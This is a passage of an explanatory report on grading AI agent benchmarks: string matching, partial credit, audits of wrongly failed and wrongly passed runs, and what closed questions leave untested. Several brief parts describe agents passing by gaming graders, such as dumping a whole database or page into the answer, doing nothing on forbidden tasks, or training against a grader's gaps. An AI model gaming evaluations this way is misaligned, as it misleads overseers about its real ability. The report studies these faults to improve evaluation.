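Order doesn't matter when the answer is a set. One TimeWarp question asks for three cycles that an article on biology mentions, and the reference answer is nitrogen, carbon and water. "Water, nitrogen, carbon" should pass. "Water, hydrogen, carbon" has two of the three correct items, so it fails under exact match and has an F1 of 0.67 if the program counts whole items instead of words.

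For a list, the program also has to check the order. In another TimeWarp question, the agent has to follow links from page to page and name the pages it visited: Technology, Skill, Experience, Learning, Knowledge, Fact. Suppose an agent puts Technology last. A set comparison gives full marks because all six items are right. A comparison by position gives zero because every item has moved. A comparison of relative order could give five out of six, because the other five items are still in the right order. If a benchmark gives partial credit for lists, its writer has to decide which of these scores to use.

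GAIA's program compares lists by position and gives no partial credit, so its questions have to specify an order. AssistantBench pairs each item in the agent's answer with the most similar item in the reference answer, then scores the pairs.

When the answer is a table, the program must also decide which rows to compare. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can collect large amounts of information into a table. Each of its 200 questions specifies the columns. The scoring rules list one or more columns that identify a row, and the columns that the answer must contain.

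For a question about every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from 2010 to May 2025, the date identifies the row. The program can then compare the city, country, venue and name of the concert on each date. This only works if no two rows share a date.

Under WideSearch's strictest score, an agent fails the task if its table has a single missing row, extra row or wrong entry. WideSearch also calculates F1 over individual entries, which gives credit for a table that is mostly right.

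Another of their questions shows the difference. It asks for a four-column table of the minimum grades that 16 universities require, so the full table has 64 entries. If an agent leaves out one university and gets the grade wrong for another, it returns 60 entries, of which 59 are right.

- Precision is 59/60, or 0.98.
- Recall is 59/64, or 0.92.
- F1 over entries is 0.95.
- F1 over complete rows is 0.90, because 14 of the agent's 15 rows are right and the reference table has 16.
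- The score for the whole table is 0.

Normalisation matters most in the identifying column, because an error there makes the whole row count as wrong. If the agent returned all 16 universities but misspelled one name, the program couldn't pair that row with anything, and all four of its entries would be marked wrong.

Whole-table scoring gets harsher as tables grow. The average GISA table has about 46 entries. If an agent got each entry right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete only 39% of such tables without an error. The concert table has 533 rows and five columns, or 2,665 entries. With 99.9% accuracy on each entry, an agent would complete it without an error about 7% of the time.

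This helps explain the results Wong and colleagues reported in 2025. The best system completed 5.1% of the tasks and individual people completed about 20%. However, F1 over entries approached 80% with enough attempts. The strict score makes sense for a user who needs a complete table and can't check it. F1 over entries is a better measure of progress because it still changes when hardly any table is perfect.

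AssistantBench uses a similar method for records with named fields. It scores each field by its type, which lets a price earn partial credit, and gives a missing field zero. It averages these scores over the reference answer's fields to get recall and over the agent's fields to get precision, then combines the two as F1.

WideSearch also compares its program's scores with human scores, which TimeWarp doesn't do for its functions. For each question, the researchers collected a response from a commercial system and had both the program and human experts score it. If the scores were less than 95% similar, they revised the question or its reference answer and tried again. This check covers every question in the benchmark, though one response per question won't reveal every fault.

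### Tests to run on the program

A comparison program can have bugs, so its writer should test it before using it on agents' answers. The following tests use "Saint Petersburg" as the reference answer.

| Test | Answer to try | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The reference answer | Saint Petersburg | Pass |
| Harmless formatting | "saint petersburg." in bold | Pass |
| Accepted alternative | St. Petersburg | Pass |
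| Negation | not Saint Petersburg but Moscow | Fail |
| Listing every candidate | Moscow, Saint Petersburg, Kazan | Fail |
| Another question's answer | 90 | Fail |
| Empty response | Nothing | Fail |
| Empty reference answer | Anything | An error and no verdict |

Ishmam and Marino ran tests like these on every TimeWarp goal. Each set of rules came with three correct answers in different wordings and three wrong answers that were nearly right. A second reviewer then tried to find answers that the rules would wrongly accept or reject. Finally, a program confirmed that the rules accepted the correct answers and rejected both the wrong ones and the reference answers to other tasks. Language models did the drafting and the second review, and the researchers checked the cases that the models flagged. The process led to corrections in five reference answers.

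Several of the tests in the table come from the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which Zhu, Jin and colleagues compiled from known benchmark faults and their own experience building benchmarks. They applied it to ten benchmarks, including GAIA and WebArena.

WebArena fails the negation and listing checks because its substring match ignores whatever else a response contains. An agent can copy out everything on a page and pass if the answer is somewhere in it. Word F1 only partly prevents this. "Moscow, Saint Petersburg, Kazan" scores 0.67, which is again higher than the score for "St. Petersburg". A word limit on the final answer stops most listing, and exact match stops all of it.

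τ-bench tests agents on customer service for an airline and a shop. An agent that answered by listing the entire database passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks.

An agent that did nothing passed 38% of the benchmark's airline tasks, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some tasks ask for something the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counts these tasks as passed if the agent leaves the database unchanged.

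WebArena has a similar weakness. Some of its tasks are impossible and have "N/A" as the reference answer, but its model judge also accepts an empty reply. ServiceNow replaced "N/A" with specific codes, such as "not found" and "permission denied". An agent now has to identify why the task is impossible, though one that always returned "not found" would still pass every task with that code.

An empty reference answer can also be a mistake in the data. In most programming languages, every piece of text contains the empty string, so a plain substring match would accept any response. Hazy Research tests that its program returns no verdict in this case. The UK AI Security Institute's scorer for mathematical answers raises an error if it can't interpret any of the reference answers.

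The program should treat its own failures the same way. TimeWarp's functions raise an error if their rules are malformed. Hazy Research's program instead marks a response wrong if the model judge is unavailable, but it records the error so that a tester can find and regrade those responses.

**Guessing.** An agent that guesses on a yes-or-no question has an even chance of being right, and small whole numbers are only a little harder to guess. Some τ-bench tasks require only that the response contain a short string such as "4". To measure the effect of guessing, a tester can run three trivial agents through the whole benchmark: one that returns nothing, one that always answers "No", and one that always gives the most common reference answer. Their scores are a baseline that any real agent should beat comfortably.

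Zhu, Jin and colleagues estimate that faults in WebArena's grading inflate scores by 1.4 to 5.2%. Part of the inflation comes from its judge. One task asks how long it takes to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport, and the reference answer is 63 minutes. An agent answered 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53, and the judge marked it correct. A number comparison would have caught the error if the question had required a single total.

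**Following the question's own instructions.** GAIA meets both of the checklist's requirements for comparing answers, since it specifies the answer format and its answers are hard to guess. But these checks wouldn't detect the fault in the astronaut question, where the program conflicts with the stated format. To find such faults, someone should write each reference answer exactly as the question asks, including any commas, signs and units, and confirm that the program accepts it.

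## How often string matching gives the wrong verdict

Testing a comparison program catches the errors its writer can think of, but finding out how often it is wrong in practice requires people to read and regrade real runs. Two groups of researchers did this in 2026. Both reviewed only runs that a benchmark had marked as failures, so their results show how often graders reject correct work but not how often they accept wrong answers.

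### Correct work that failed

*Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (Gan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT 5.5 on all 165 tasks of WebArena-Lite, a shorter version of WebArena. The agent worked on copies of websites such as a shop, a forum and a map. It had a limit of either 15 or 25 actions (steps) and always kept a running memory of its progress. In two of the four settings, it also received written guidance that described a route through the site but was not supposed to contain the answer.

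WebArena's own evaluator graded each run, and reviewers then checked the runs it had marked as failed. They changed a verdict only if the records showed that the agent had met the task's requirements. They accepted correct answers in a different format, with harmless extra words, or in a different order if the task hadn't specified an order. They didn't accept half-completed forms or claims supported only by the agent's own memory.

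| Setting | Successes before review | Successes after review | Recovered | Share of successes the evaluator accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps | 49 | 58 | 9 | 0.84 |
| 15 steps with guidance | 49 | 61 | 12 | 0.80 |
| 25 steps | 43 | 57 | 14 | 0.75 |
| 25 steps with guidance | 51 | 63 | 12 | 0.81 |

The review overturned 47 of the 468 failure verdicts, about 10%, which raised the scores by 5.45 to 8.49 percentage points. In the setting with the highest score, 102 failures remained, and in 32 of them the agent had mostly scrolled up and down without learning anything new.

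String matching caused only some of the 47 errors. WebArena compares text on some tasks and checks web addresses or page contents on others. Gan and colleagues list strict formatting, missed changes to a website and incompatible final actions as common causes, but they don't say how many errors each caused.

Some of the corrections are also debatable. One task was to find the driving time from Joe Biden's hometown to Bridgeport. The agent found the answer, about three hours and 24 minutes, but issued final actions in an invalid format. The reviewers treat this as successful reasoning that was graded wrongly, but a user whose software needed a valid final action might call it a failure.

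Dong and colleagues had reviewed a broader set of failures in July 2026, with fewer from each benchmark. They took 150 failed runs from public collections, including 93 from *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025). Two language models from different companies labelled every run. Two groups of people then independently labelled 104 of the runs, including all 74 on which the models disagreed.

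They concluded that 23 of the 150 verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the grader had rejected a correct result, and in the other 7 the task was broken.

| Benchmark | What the grader checks | Failures reviewed | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Files and settings on a virtual computer | 57 | 8 |
| WebArena | Answer text, web addresses and page contents | 23 | 5 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, plus images | 23 | 3 |
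| WorkArena | Records in a business system | 24 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer text | 23 | 0 |

Dong and colleagues attribute all five WebArena errors to string matching. In one, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a books forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five posts, but the evaluator marked the answer wrong.

Five out of 23 is 22%, about twice the rate in the October audit. With so few runs, though, the two results don't conflict.

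The researchers found broken tasks in AssistantBench but no false negatives. This may be due more to how they chose the runs than to the accuracy of its string matching. They sampled only runs that scored zero, and AssistantBench gives partial credit. A correct answer in an unexpected form, such as "St. Petersburg" for "Saint Petersburg", would usually have scored above zero and been left out.

OSWorld's eight errors show that checking files and settings doesn't avoid the problem. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an OSWorld task in which an agent saved a picture as "Mount Huashan.jpg". The script marked this as a failure because it accepted only "Huashan Mountain.jpg", "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Hua.jpg". The benchmark's makers had followed the usual advice to list alternatives but missed a reasonable one.

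Human and model reviewers also disagree about what counts as a success. On the 104 runs that all of them labelled, the share of verdicts they considered wrong ranged from 7.7% for one of the models to 20.2% for one of the human groups. When Dong and colleagues removed the screenshots from the evidence, one model found eight false negatives instead of 14, and the other found six instead of ten, so an audit that relies on text records alone will probably undercount false negatives.

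### What the errors do to a score

A benchmark's score depends on how often the agent succeeds and on both kinds of grading error:

observed score = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Here *p* is the true success rate, *s* is the share of successes the grader accepts, and *f* is the share of failures it accepts. A perfect grader has *s* = 1 and *f* = 0, so the observed score equals *p*.

The October audit gives values for *s* if *f* is assumed to be zero, meaning that every run the evaluator accepted was a real success. With 15 steps and no guidance, the evaluator accepted 49 of 58 successes, so *s* is 0.84. With 25 steps and no guidance, it accepted 43 of 57, so *s* is 0.75. The values for the other two settings fall in between.

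These grading differences account for nearly all of the apparent decline in the results of the agent without guidance when its limit rose from 15 steps to 25. Before the review, its successes seemed to fall from 49 to 43. After the review, they fell from 58 to 57.

The comparison is more useful for illustrating the arithmetic than for measuring the effect of extra steps, because Gan and colleagues ran each task only once per setting and say that the two limits are not directly comparable.

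The review also changed the apparent effect of guidance. Before the review, guidance made no difference to the total at 15 steps and added eight tasks at 25, so it seemed to help only agents allowed more steps. After the review, it added three tasks at 15 steps and six at 25, so most of that contrast disappeared. Neither corrected gain is statistically significant, so the guidance may not have helped at all.

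The formula also shows why false negatives matter more as agents improve. Suppose a grader accepts 80% of successes and no failures. An agent that succeeds on 20% of tasks scores 16%, four points too low, while one that succeeds on 90% scores 72%, 18 points too low. A perfect agent would score 80%, and its developers might spend months trying to fix failures that were actually grading errors.

### When errors favour one agent over another

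If the grader makes the same errors for every agent, the scores are wrong but the ranking is right. Rearranging the formula shows why:

observed score = f + (s − f) × p

When *s* and *f* are the same for every agent and *s* is larger than *f*, a higher true success rate always gives a higher observed score, but the gaps between agents shrink. With *s* at 0.8 and *f* at 0.05, a true difference of 10 points appears as 7.5 points, so it takes more tasks to tell the agents apart.

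Grading errors can reverse a ranking when they affect some agents more than others. Suppose one agent succeeds on 60% of tasks but writes long answers, and the grader accepts 75% of its successes. It scores 45%. Another agent succeeds on 55% but answers briefly, and the grader accepts 90% of its successes. This weaker agent scores 49.5% and ranks higher.

When Lù and colleagues asked experts to judge runs that WebArena had already graded, the experts ranked GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL in the opposite order from the benchmark's rules. In one of their examples, the reference answer is "Acadia National Park", and an agent failed because it gave the park's name in a full sentence.

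Researchers had seen the same effect in question answering before agents became common. In *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023) graded systems' answers by hand and compared the results with string matching. Every system scored higher when graded by hand, but the gains varied widely. InstructGPT, an early chat-style model, gained nearly 60 percentage points when prompted without examples and drew level with the leading systems. More than half of the failures under string matching were answers that meant the same as a reference answer.

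Response length still matters with newer systems. *NeuroState-Bench* (Jia, 2026) tests whether models keep track of facts while distracting information arrives. In one task, a courier called Rina meets the conditions for a delivery, and a later note is meant to make another courier look eligible. A program normalises each response and matches it against the reference answer.

Two people checked 193 of the program's decisions, chosen to include similar numbers of acceptances and rejections. The program was correct on 86% of concise responses and 65% of verbose ones, excluding unclear cases. An agent that explains its answers could therefore score lower than an equally accurate agent that doesn't.

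Unstated assumptions about how models will write their answers can also distort scores. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for agent benchmarks cites work by Hynek Kydlíček and Greg Gandenberger that found such assumptions caused a 5.3% underestimate. A developer who learns the assumptions can raise an agent's score without improving the agent.

### Wrong answers that passed

Neither 2026 audit can estimate *f*, because neither looked at runs that had passed. A few other studies did.

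| Source | What the grader covered | Passes that reviewers judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lù and colleagues | Several web benchmarks | 16.2% |
| Lù and colleagues | WebArena only | 21.0% |
| Lù and colleagues | AssistantBench only | 75.0% |
| Jia | Short responses about tracked facts | 0 of 97 |
| *Agentic Reward Modeling* | OSWorld-Verified | None |

The AssistantBench figure is alarming but is probably based on very few runs. Exact-match scores on that benchmark were in single digits in 2024, so an agent from that year would have passed only a few tasks.

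A grader can have a low *f* even when many of its passes are wrong. Lù and colleagues found that the rules accepted only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. If agents succeed on 30 of every 100 tasks, the rules would accept about 17 of those 30. If 16.2% of all passes are wrong, about three of the 70 failures must also pass, so *f* is roughly 0.05. The observed score would be 20%, while the true rate is 30%.

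In that example the two errors partly cancel, and on WebArena they might cancel almost completely. If 21% of the passes in the October audit were also wrong, about ten of the 49 successes that the evaluator accepted with 15 steps and no guidance would be false, leaving 39. Adding the nine that reviewers recovered gives 48, close to the original 49 and well below the corrected 58.

This is only an illustration, since the 21% comes from older agents and GPT 5.5 may give fewer wrong answers that happen to pass. But it shows how an audit that corrects only failures can make a score less accurate, because it can raise the score but never lower it.

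*Surfer 2* (Andreux, Bakler and colleagues, 2025) reports that WebArena grades 176 tasks by substring match and 45 by exact match. Substring matching is the more lenient method, so false positives are plausible, which fits the inflated WebArena scores that Zhu and colleagues reported.

The two studies that found no false positives have limits. Even with 97 correct acceptances out of 97, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 4%. Jia's tasks are also artificial, with specific details that an agent is unlikely to state by accident. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, two people judged the runs, and the researchers kept the script's verdict where the two disagreed, so a pass that only one of them doubted would have remained a pass.

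Researchers can also look for wrong answers that a grader would accept, whether or not any agent has given them. *Veritas* (2026) reports an audit of this kind, in which a language model read grading programs and wrote answers designed to expose their faults. Some graders were too strict, but more often they were too lenient. In DeepSWE, a programming benchmark, the graders for 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to a correct solution with one piece removed. One biology grader did not penalize agents for adding wrong genes to their lists.

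Most of these graders run code or compare databases instead of matching strings. The results also show what could pass but don't measure how often it does. An agent trained by trial and error against such a grader is more likely to find its gaps than one that has never seen it, so *f* may rise as developers use a benchmark for training.

### Repairing WebArena

ServiceNow addressed these problems in WebArena Verified by auditing all 812 tasks, clarifying ambiguous instructions and replacing substring matching with comparisons suited to each type of data. When a task requires the agent to change something on a website, the new grader checks the stored data to confirm the change.

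ServiceNow reports that this reduced false negatives by about 11% for the one baseline agent it evaluated. If the reduction is relative, most false negatives remain, but if it is 11 percentage points, it is larger than any correction in the October audit. Testing one agent can't show whether the new grader is equally fair to agents that write in different styles.

The repaired version makes later corrections easier. According to ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, each run stores the agent's response and a record of its network traffic, so a tester can regrade old runs without restarting the websites. The results also include the benchmark's version number and checksums, short codes that change whenever the grading code or the tasks change.

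Version numbers matter because even the repaired benchmark has changed. ServiceNow first described a "Hard" subset of 137 tasks, but its documentation lists 258 tasks. Two agents' scores on "WebArena Verified Hard" may therefore come from different sets of tasks.

Papers can also report results from the repaired benchmark under the old name. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (Wei, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 60.1% for GPT-5.2 in a table labelled "WebArena", although, according to the appendix, the benchmark was WebArena Verified. A difference between this score and an older WebArena score could partly reflect the change in grader.

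Andreux and colleagues at H Company, which develops the Surfer 2 agent, made their own corrections to 71 tasks, nearly 9% of the benchmark. Some fixed misspellings, such as "canlled" for "cancelled". Others changed the reference answer, which for one question about orders went from 24 to 21. They also replaced string matching with a majority vote of five model judges.

Surfer 2 scored 69.6% with the 71 task corrections and 67.4% without them. The difference is about 18 tasks, so most of the corrections probably didn't affect its score. Both scores use the model judges, so the comparison doesn't show what Surfer 2 would have scored under the original string matching.

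The developers were scoring their own agent, so the corrected score calls for some caution even if every correction was right. A team that reviews its agent's failures will notice reference answers that wrongly count against it, but it has less reason to investigate tasks that the agent passed. The developers also published the uncorrected score, which lets readers see how much depends on the corrections. It would be better still if someone outside the company chose and checked the corrections.

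### Conditions under which string matching has been reliable

**The question states the format, and the agent follows it.** GAIA provides the clearest evidence. An observed score is a weighted average of the share of correct answers the program accepts (*s*) and the share of wrong answers it accepts (*f*), so it can't be higher than both. The top system on GAIA's ranking scored 93.36% on the hidden answers. The program is very unlikely to accept more than 93% of wrong answers, so it almost certainly accepted at least 93% of that system's correct ones. WebArena's evaluator accepted 75 to 84% of correct answers in the October audit. But the developers of a leading system have had years to learn GAIA's format, so a new agent might do worse.

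**The answer can take only a few forms.** Names, dates and numbers usually meet this condition, but descriptions usually don't. In Jia's audit, the program did especially badly on tasks about following an earlier rule, where reviewers overturned 12 of its 16 rejections. One reference answer in that group is "verified badge + relay approval", which an agent could phrase correctly in many ways.

Asking for a structured response doesn't solve this by itself. Jia reran the same 193 questions and required the models to put their answers in a separate field. About 92% of the responses had a valid structure, but the program matched only 51% of the answers, compared with 50% before. Reviewers had considered at least 74% of the original responses correct. The models may have answered differently the second time, but the most likely explanation is that a separate field helps the program find the answer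 without making the wording match. ServiceNow's approach is more promising because it combines structured responses with rules for each type of data.

**Numerical answers have a suitable tolerance.** *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) asks agents for figures from scanned financial records. It allows about a dollar for rounding in dollar amounts and a small fraction of a percent for other answers. It keeps each range narrow enough to exclude likely mistakes, such as a misread digit or a figure from the neighbouring year. For this kind of question, a program is both cheaper than a model judge and stricter about small errors. A model judge with the same reference answers passed 32 wrong answers, most of them only one digit off.

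**People have checked both passes and failures.** A tester can estimate the true success rate from two samples:

true rate = observed score × share of passes that are right + (1 − observed score) × share of failures that are really successes

Suppose an agent scores 40%. Reviewers read 100 of its passes and find that 95 are right, then read 100 of its failures and find that 8 should have passed. The estimated true rate is 0.40 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.08, or 42.8%. The tester should repeat the check for each agent in a close comparison, because the grader may misjudge one agent's wording more often than another's.

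## What the rewritten question no longer tests

Reviewers can correct a benchmark's score by regrading its runs, but the score still measures only how well an agent answers closed questions. Mialon and colleagues concede that real users would leave out many of the details that make GAIA's questions seem unnatural.

The GAIA paper names other limits too. The benchmark doesn't grade the steps that lead to an answer, because several routes can be right and the paper found no simple way to score them. Every question is in standard English and many depend on English web pages, so the benchmark can't measure how useful an assistant is to people who don't speak English, which the paper estimates is about 80% of the world. The questions also never require an agent to do more on a website than click. Testing whether it can post a comment or book a meeting would risk spamming real sites, so the paper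 leaves such tasks for later work.

### Questions that disappear and questions that change

Benchmark makers may leave out a request because they can't turn it into a short-answer task (loss by selection), or keep it but change what it asks (loss by rewriting).

AssistantBench dropped 44% of the tasks from its first survey, which gives a rough idea of how much can be lost through selection. Some of the dropped tasks may have had other faults. But the participants knew the conditions in advance, so they probably held back other requests that plainly didn't meet them.

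Rules about sources and grading also exclude some tasks. *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a Korean test with 300 checked questions, bars any question that relies on private, paid, downloaded or non-textual sources, so it doesn't test whether an agent can handle a subscription database or a user's own files. *Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives advice drawn from Terminal-Bench, which tests agents on command-line work. Bercovich would reject a task such as "make this game more fun", which a games company might well pay for, because its grading is subjective.

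Readers can often spot a loss by selection, because benchmark makers usually publish their rules. A loss by rewriting is harder to see, because a question on the same subject remains. Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *DeepSearchQA*, present 900 research tasks, one of which begins with a person who wants to move to a new city. The agent must do the following:

1. Find the cities with an average house price below £200,000 in the 2023 Hometrack index.
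2. Keep the five English cities with the most green space, according to Ordnance Survey.
3. Keep the three of those with the highest employment, according to the Office for National Statistics.
4. Remove any city that introduced a clean air zone before January 2024.

Suppose the person had first written only, "I can spend £200,000 and I drive. Where should I move?" Both this looser version and the closed one are about choosing a city, but in the closed one the agent has to apply a choice that somebody has already made.

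### The losses one by one

An agent no longer has to notice that a request is vague and ask about it. The looser message doesn't mention whether the person needs a job, has children or wants to stay near family, so a good adviser would ask. The closed version requires no such questions. The order of its steps also depends on an unstated judgement, since a city that ranked sixth for green space and first for employment would be dropped before anyone looked at jobs. An adviser might point this out, but an agent would get no credit for doing so.

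The task also no longer tests whether an agent can choose among sources, because it names three of them. For somebody who doesn't know British statistics, finding out which house price index to trust could be a large part of the work. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that rely on the first or most prominent source when sources conflict. An agent can rarely make that mistake when the question names the source. Leaving the source out would make the agent choose, but the question might then have two defensible answers, as AssistantBench's question about rainy days in Seattle does.

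An agent can match the reference answer without citing any sources, though someone about to buy a house would want links to the sources of the figures. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) grades long reports on the quality and relevance of the literature an agent cites and on whether its statements are faithful to the evidence. Short-answer tests can check some of this too. *BrowseComp-Plus* asks agents to cite their sources along with the answer, and a tester can score those citations because people have marked the documents that support each answer.

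Short-answer tasks also don't test how well an agent decides how much to say, because the instructions limit the answer's length. GAIA requires as few words as possible, and a DeepSearchQA task about vaccination requires a comma-separated list with no additional text. Without such limits, length varies widely between products. *ResearchRubrics* (2025) found that research reports averaged about 7,500 words from Gemini, 6,300 from ChatGPT and 1,800 from Perplexity. The longer reports tended to meet more of the grading criteria, partly because they contained more information. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found no straight-line relationship between length and quality, and suggests that the best length lies within some range.

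A question rewritten to have one answer no longer tests whether the agent can tell when a search is complete. The agent can stop once a candidate meets every condition, and the question's wording implies that such a candidate exists. If the agent is asked for every clinical trial of an mRNA vaccine that began in 2024, it has no clear stopping point and has to judge whether there are trials it hasn't found.

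Gupta and colleagues' results show how hard this is. Their best system, Google's Gemini Deep Research, returned exactly the right answers on 66% of tasks. On another 10% it found every answer but added wrong ones, on about 14% it found only some of the answers, and on the remaining 10% it failed completely. Its F1 score, which gives credit for partly correct lists, was 82, about 15 points above the share it got exactly right. So the agent often found correct answers but stopped searching too early or too late. Closed questions can test this if the answer is a set or a table, as it also is in GISA and WideSearch.

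Writing a synthesis is harder to restore to the test. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) says that a report writer has to reconcile conflicting evidence and organise a whole document, as well as find isolated facts. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) notes that a report has no single correct version and that people can validly judge its quality from several perspectives.

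In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), four agents wrote 200 reports on 50 Chinese research tasks. Three experts scored each report from 0 to 100 on comprehensiveness, insight, instruction following and readability. Of these, a one-line answer mainly tests instruction following. The person who wants to move, for example, might learn more from a comparison of three cities, including their drawbacks, than from the name of the one that passed every filter.

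Finally, an agent can get full marks without reaching the answer by sound steps. In the earlier example with five ages, two different methods both gave 14.79. Yu and colleagues list several such weaknesses in search agents, including relying on the short extracts in search results without opening the pages. When Mialon and colleagues tested GPT-4 without tools in 2023, it answered some questions for which people had used a browser, mostly because it had memorised facts needed along the way.

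Zhu and colleagues recorded a human search for each GISA question to make the steps easier to study. A browser extension logged the annotator's searches, the links they opened and the time they took. If a checker later corrected an answer, the new answer had to follow from the recorded pages. Testers can therefore compare an agent's route with one that works, although a different route isn't necessarily worse. For this reason, Bercovich thinks graders should ignore the route except to prevent cheating. He argues that a task shouldn't require one text editor when another would work.

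### Starting from a need or from an answer

How much a closed question differs from a real request also depends on what its writer started with. AssistantBench's first tasks began with something a person needed to know, and their writers then had to add detail. BrowseComp's writers started with answers and wrote questions to fit them.

*Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) says that human trainers wrote BrowseComp's questions to be hard to solve but easy to check. *Superintelligent Retrieval Agent* (2026) says that many questions of this type describe their target indirectly, so an agent can't search for it by name.

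*BrowseComp-Plus* reproduces an example question that asks for the title of a research publication from before June 2023 that mentions cultural traditions, scientific processes and culinary innovations. One of the publication's three co-authors was an assistant professor in West Bengal, and another has a PhD. The answer is *The Fundamentals of Bread Making: The Science of Bread*.

Someone who wanted this publication would probably know that it was about bread and might not know where its authors worked, but the question states where they worked and hides the subject. It also includes a condition about the PhD, which excludes few academic authors. *K-BrowseComp* calls this structure parallel branching, because the agent has to find the one item that meets several independent conditions. Its 300 questions are split almost evenly between this structure and multi-hop, where the agent needs one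 finding to look for the next.

*SAGE* (2026), which tests searches for scientific papers, is even further from ordinary requests. Its short questions draw on facts such as the number of authors or the length of the title, which people rarely search by, as well as details from figures and tables, and links to other papers with at least four of the same references. The answer is always the paper the question was made from.

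| Benchmark | What the writer had first | Where the details come from |
|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | A recent need for information | The need, plus limits such as a date |
| GISA | Curiosity about something on a web page | The question, plus columns and sorting rules |
| BLUR | An item whose name the writer had forgotten | What the writer could remember |
| BrowseComp | An answer | Facts about the answer that make it hard to find |
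| *SAGE* | A scientific paper | The paper's features and its links to other papers |

BLUR shows that a question can be natural even when its writer already knows the answer. Like BrowseComp's writers, BLUR's writers had one item in mind, such as the book with a snowman on its cover. But they described it with details that people remember, whereas BrowseComp's writers chose details to make the search difficult.

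Zhu and colleagues object that the backward method often produces questions that differ from what people want to know, that a person might not be able to solve some of them by searching forward from the question, and that an agent tuned to do well on them may not become more useful. They also criticise tests that only require an agent to dig for one fact, because many real needs involve collecting a lot of information from different places.

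The objection about solving forward is the easiest to check, because GISA's recorded searches show that a person reached each answer from the question. The claim about usefulness is plausible, but testing it would require comparing agents before and after training on each kind of question.

GISA isn't a sample of real requests either. Its annotators, 15 graduate students specialising in information retrieval, browsed sites in ten subject areas taken from BrowseComp. Someone curious about martial law in South Korea would rarely ask for a table of every president with a rule for sorting the rows.

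Gupta and colleagues also criticize single-answer tests, arguing that they reward an agent for finding one obscure item, while much real research needs a complete list. DeepSearchQA requires complete lists, but some of its questions are still unnatural. One task is to list the US states where the death rate from the leading cause of death was between 229.8 and 268.1 per 100,000. The writer seems to have taken those limits from a map's legend. Another is to list the years in which NVIDIA's share price rose by more than 125% while the US economy grew by more than 2.5%.

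### What a narrow test can still measure

A test can be useful without resembling daily work. Programming contests set short, exact problems that few programmers meet in their jobs. They can show who is good at devising algorithms under pressure, though not who writes code that colleagues can maintain. BrowseComp can be useful in the same way if its scores reflect skill and persistence in searching. Gupta and colleagues accept part of this defence, saying that single-answer tests helped researchers study navigation and search strategy separately from other abilities.

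*BrowseComp-Plus* provides some evidence that short-answer questions still test an agent's persistence. In its tests, the stronger agents generally achieved their higher accuracy by making more searches. But a better search tool raised accuracy while reducing the number of searches, so a score doesn't measure persistence alone. Scores on older questions are also weaker evidence of persistence, because models can answer many of those questions from memory.

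Bercovich argues more broadly for exact questions. He thinks a task should be hard because of the work it requires, but he has seen writers take a task that an agent can solve and delete words until the agent fails. To find out whether a missing detail matters, he suggests adding it and running the agent again. If the task goes from very hard to very easy, it was only testing whether the agent knew one unstated fact.

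This is a good reason not to withhold details in a test where the agent can't ask for them. But in ordinary use, the user often knows the missing fact, and the agent can ask for it. Adding the fact to the question makes the test fairer but also removes the need to ask. Bercovich himself notes that few people write a full page of precise requirements before giving an agent a task.

He also warns against specifying too much. A task that lists every step tests whether the agent can follow a procedure, but a person who needed the result would have described that instead of the steps. InfiAgent-DABench's constraints name the statistical method, so an agent can score well on them without knowing which method suits the data. A test maker could leave the method out of some questions and score those by whether the agent's method was defensible, though a string match couldn't do that.

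### Evidence that links short answers to open work

The losses would matter less if short-answer scores predicted how well agents do open work. To show that they do, researchers would need to know what people ask agents to do and score the same agents on both kinds of task.

*Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* describes typical requests to research agents as more complex and open-ended than multi-step search questions. Its test queries range from detailed requirements to broad inquiries, and several commercial systems produced a report on each. This supports including open requests in a test, but it doesn't measure how common they are. A count from the logs of a widely used agent would measure that. The closest evidence on real queries is Min and colleagues' 2020 study of ambiguous Google searches, which is older and doesn't involve agents.

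Developers already test report writing separately. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) compares a family of search agents with ten others on 50 research requests, scoring each report for quality and factual accuracy. MiroThinker-H1 came first for quality but only came close to the best ChatGPT agent on accuracy. If quality and accuracy scores can rank agents differently, a single short-answer score can't predict both rankings.

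In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that the research group Epoch AI does regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards the group applies to its employees. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. The two models were also nearly tied on Epoch's benchmark index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

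Both scores still counted as failures, because Epoch would have rejected or revised the same work from an employee. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models in November, including the successors to that pair, and none met the employee standard. Even the two models that lead Epoch's index fell short, so a model can top a set of benchmarks without doing the work as well as an employer expects.

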